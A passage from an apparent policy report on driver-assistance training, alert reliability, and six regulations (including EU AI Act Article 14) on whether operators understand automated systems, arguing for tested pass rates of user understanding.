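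Before any sign of a hazard, the responsibility group glanced at the other task for three seconds or longer 75% less often than the untrained group (95% confidence interval 35% to 90%). When a hazard developed, they also took over earlier than either of the other groups. The training on limits had neither benefit.

But neither video affected whether drivers took over, which they did in 86% of events. The training also did not significantly change how close they came to the vehicle ahead. The responsibility video clearly improved attention, but its effect on safety is less certain.

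A questionnaire could have missed this benefit. In an earlier remote study, DeGuzman and Donmez (2022), in *Drivers don't need to learn all ADAS limitations*, found no difference between the two approaches in what people knew or how much they intended to rely on the assistance. (ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems.)

*Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers’ Understanding of and Performance* (Zhang, Kim and Brennan, 2025) reports two simulator experiments with 60 drivers each, in which training improved knowledge but no type of training led to significantly better decisions than another. In the first experiment, one group answered practice questions and received feedback. Its knowledge scores on adaptive cruise control rose from 62% to 91%, while those of a group with basic training rose from 70% to 82%. The feedback group had more room to improve, which accounts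 for part of its larger gain. In the driving test, the groups made the right decision in 68% to 72% of cases.

Both experiments behind this null result lacked an untrained group, so they cannot show whether training improved decisions compared with no training. The right decision at a system limit was usually to switch the system off. In the first experiment, however, the systems were programmed to keep working at those limits, so a driver who left one on and watched it closely came to no harm but was still counted as wrong.

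The second experiment compared videos with training in a real car. Drivers trained in the car gained more knowledge but did not make better decisions overall. On a sharp curve with adaptive cruise control, 18 of the 30 drivers with in-car training decided correctly, compared with 19 of the 30 with video training. In a construction zone, the counts were 18 and 17. These results hardly support Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that in-car training may have helped in situations that resembled the practice, such as these.

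Practice with rare states looks more promising in DeGuzman's simulator study. Its journal version, *Training benefits driver behaviour while using automation with an attention monitoring system* (2024), reports added benefits for events that the training covered. If that is right, instructors should choose the events carefully. Operators of a mobile robot, for example, see it stop for people every day, so they would gain more from practising a restart after a fault.

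### Routine alerts and outdated lessons

In DeGuzman's experiment, each additional percentage point in the monitor's rate of false visual alerts was associated with about 5% more long glances away from the road. Drivers may have learned to ignore the alerts, but the glances could also have raised the false-alert rate, since drivers who often looked away for nearly three seconds gave the monitor more chances to give a false alert.

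A simulator session of an hour or two is too short to show how people respond to an alert after a year of use. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) reviewed 103 papers and found only one long-term study in everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. They also found that existing displays are often simple but hard to extend without overloading the user. Adding a line of text for every exception may therefore make the important line harder to find.

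Training has a similar problem because people forget it and software changes can make it outdated. The Tesla drivers in Iowa, for example, would have to relearn what a newer version does at red lights. Drivers of a Level 2 car remain responsible for watching the road even after an update changes what the car can detect. Training about this responsibility should therefore stay correct longer than training about the car's limits, although people may forget either.

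Manufacturers should not rely on a release note alone when an update changes what an input does. The car could present an explanation of the change and one question about it the next time the driver uses that function while parked. This would interrupt the driver, so manufacturers should reserve it for changes that could make an old habit dangerous.

### What the rules require

Rules can require a visible indication, training, or proof that users understood. The table compares six of them.

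| Rule | Scope and status | What operators must be able to see or do | Training or instructions | Proof of understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 171 | Level 2 cars in countries that apply it; in force since September 2024 | See whether the system is active and when they must re-engage | Information that does not overstate what the system can do | Evidence from the manufacturer, but no set pass rate |
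| US rule 14 CFR 25.1302 | Flight decks of new airliner designs; in force since 2013 | See the effects of their own actions, where safety depends on it | Assumes a trained crew | The manufacturer must show that such a crew can do its tasks safely; no set pass rate |
| IEC 62366-1 | Medical devices; a 2015 standard, amended in 2020 | Depends on the risks of the device | The test plan must state what training users receive | A final evaluation, usually with representative users; no set pass rate |
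| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU; applies from 20 January 2027 | See what some autonomous machines are about to do | Instructions for use | No user test specified |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk AI; applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stop it | A separate article requires trained overseers | No user test specified |
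| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons; 2023 version | See the system's status and switch its functions on and off | Required, with periodic review | Realistic testing, but no set pass rate for understanding |

The US flight-deck rule requires equipment's behavior to be "predictable and unambiguous" to the crew. The autothrottle mode in the Asiana crash would be hard to reconcile with that requirement, but regulators certified the aircraft, a Boeing 777, in 1995, long before the rule existed.

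The Machinery Regulation comes closest to requiring the stop display described above. It requires certain machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy to communicate to operators what they are "going to do and why". A robot that follows fixed rules may fall outside this provision. The regulation's definition of an operator covers people who run, clean or repair the machine, so it does not clearly include a visitor who walks past.

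Article 14 of the AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, and halt it safely with a stop button or similar procedure. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Article 14 does not directly apply to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU rules. It also does not cover a software agent just because the agent can delete someone's email.

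The medical standard is the most specific about testing. The manufacturer must identify the situations in which a mistake could cause harm and evaluate whether people can use the finished device safely in them. If it uses a usability test for this, the participants must represent the intended users. The plan must also state how much time has to pass between training and the test, which makes it harder to hide forgetting by testing people right after training.

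After investigating the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) noted that the United States lacks federal guidelines for Level 2 systems. In April it recommended that new Level 2 cars warn drivers about repeated short glances away from the road, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. It also asked for records of driver alerts and of drivers' rejected attempts to switch the system on. These measures could reveal misunderstandings after the event, but the NTSB did not recommend testing, before a system goes on sale, whether drivers understand it.

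### The case for a pass rate

All six rules leave room to argue about what counts as sufficient understanding. A required pass rate would base that judgment on test results instead of the designer's opinion. In the German dashboard experiment, even people who saw the display designed to be informative were wrong about their own role in 27% of answers. A reviewer who found the display's wording clear might well have approved it.

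The main objection is that companies would design products to pass the test. A manufacturer that knew the questions could print the answers on the display, or give participants a lesson that customers would not receive. The training experiments suggest that it could also pass a knowledge test without improving what people do, and a display that scores well in video tests could still fail on a motorway.

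Regulators could reduce this problem by having an independent body choose the situations and keep them secret until the test. Participants should receive only the instruction that real users get, and should have to act as well as answer questions. Such a test would cost more than a questionnaire, and a small manufacturer might struggle to pay for it.

A single overall score would still be a mistake, because correct answers about the battery could offset dangerously wrong ones about whether a robot will move. The pass rate should apply to a few beliefs that could get someone hurt, and the test should have enough participants to support the claim. The medical approach, which requires the manufacturer to examine serious errors and their causes, is a useful addition because a display can pass and still have a fault worth correcting. The manufacturer should repeat the relevant part of the test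 whenever an update changes what an input does or what ends a stop.
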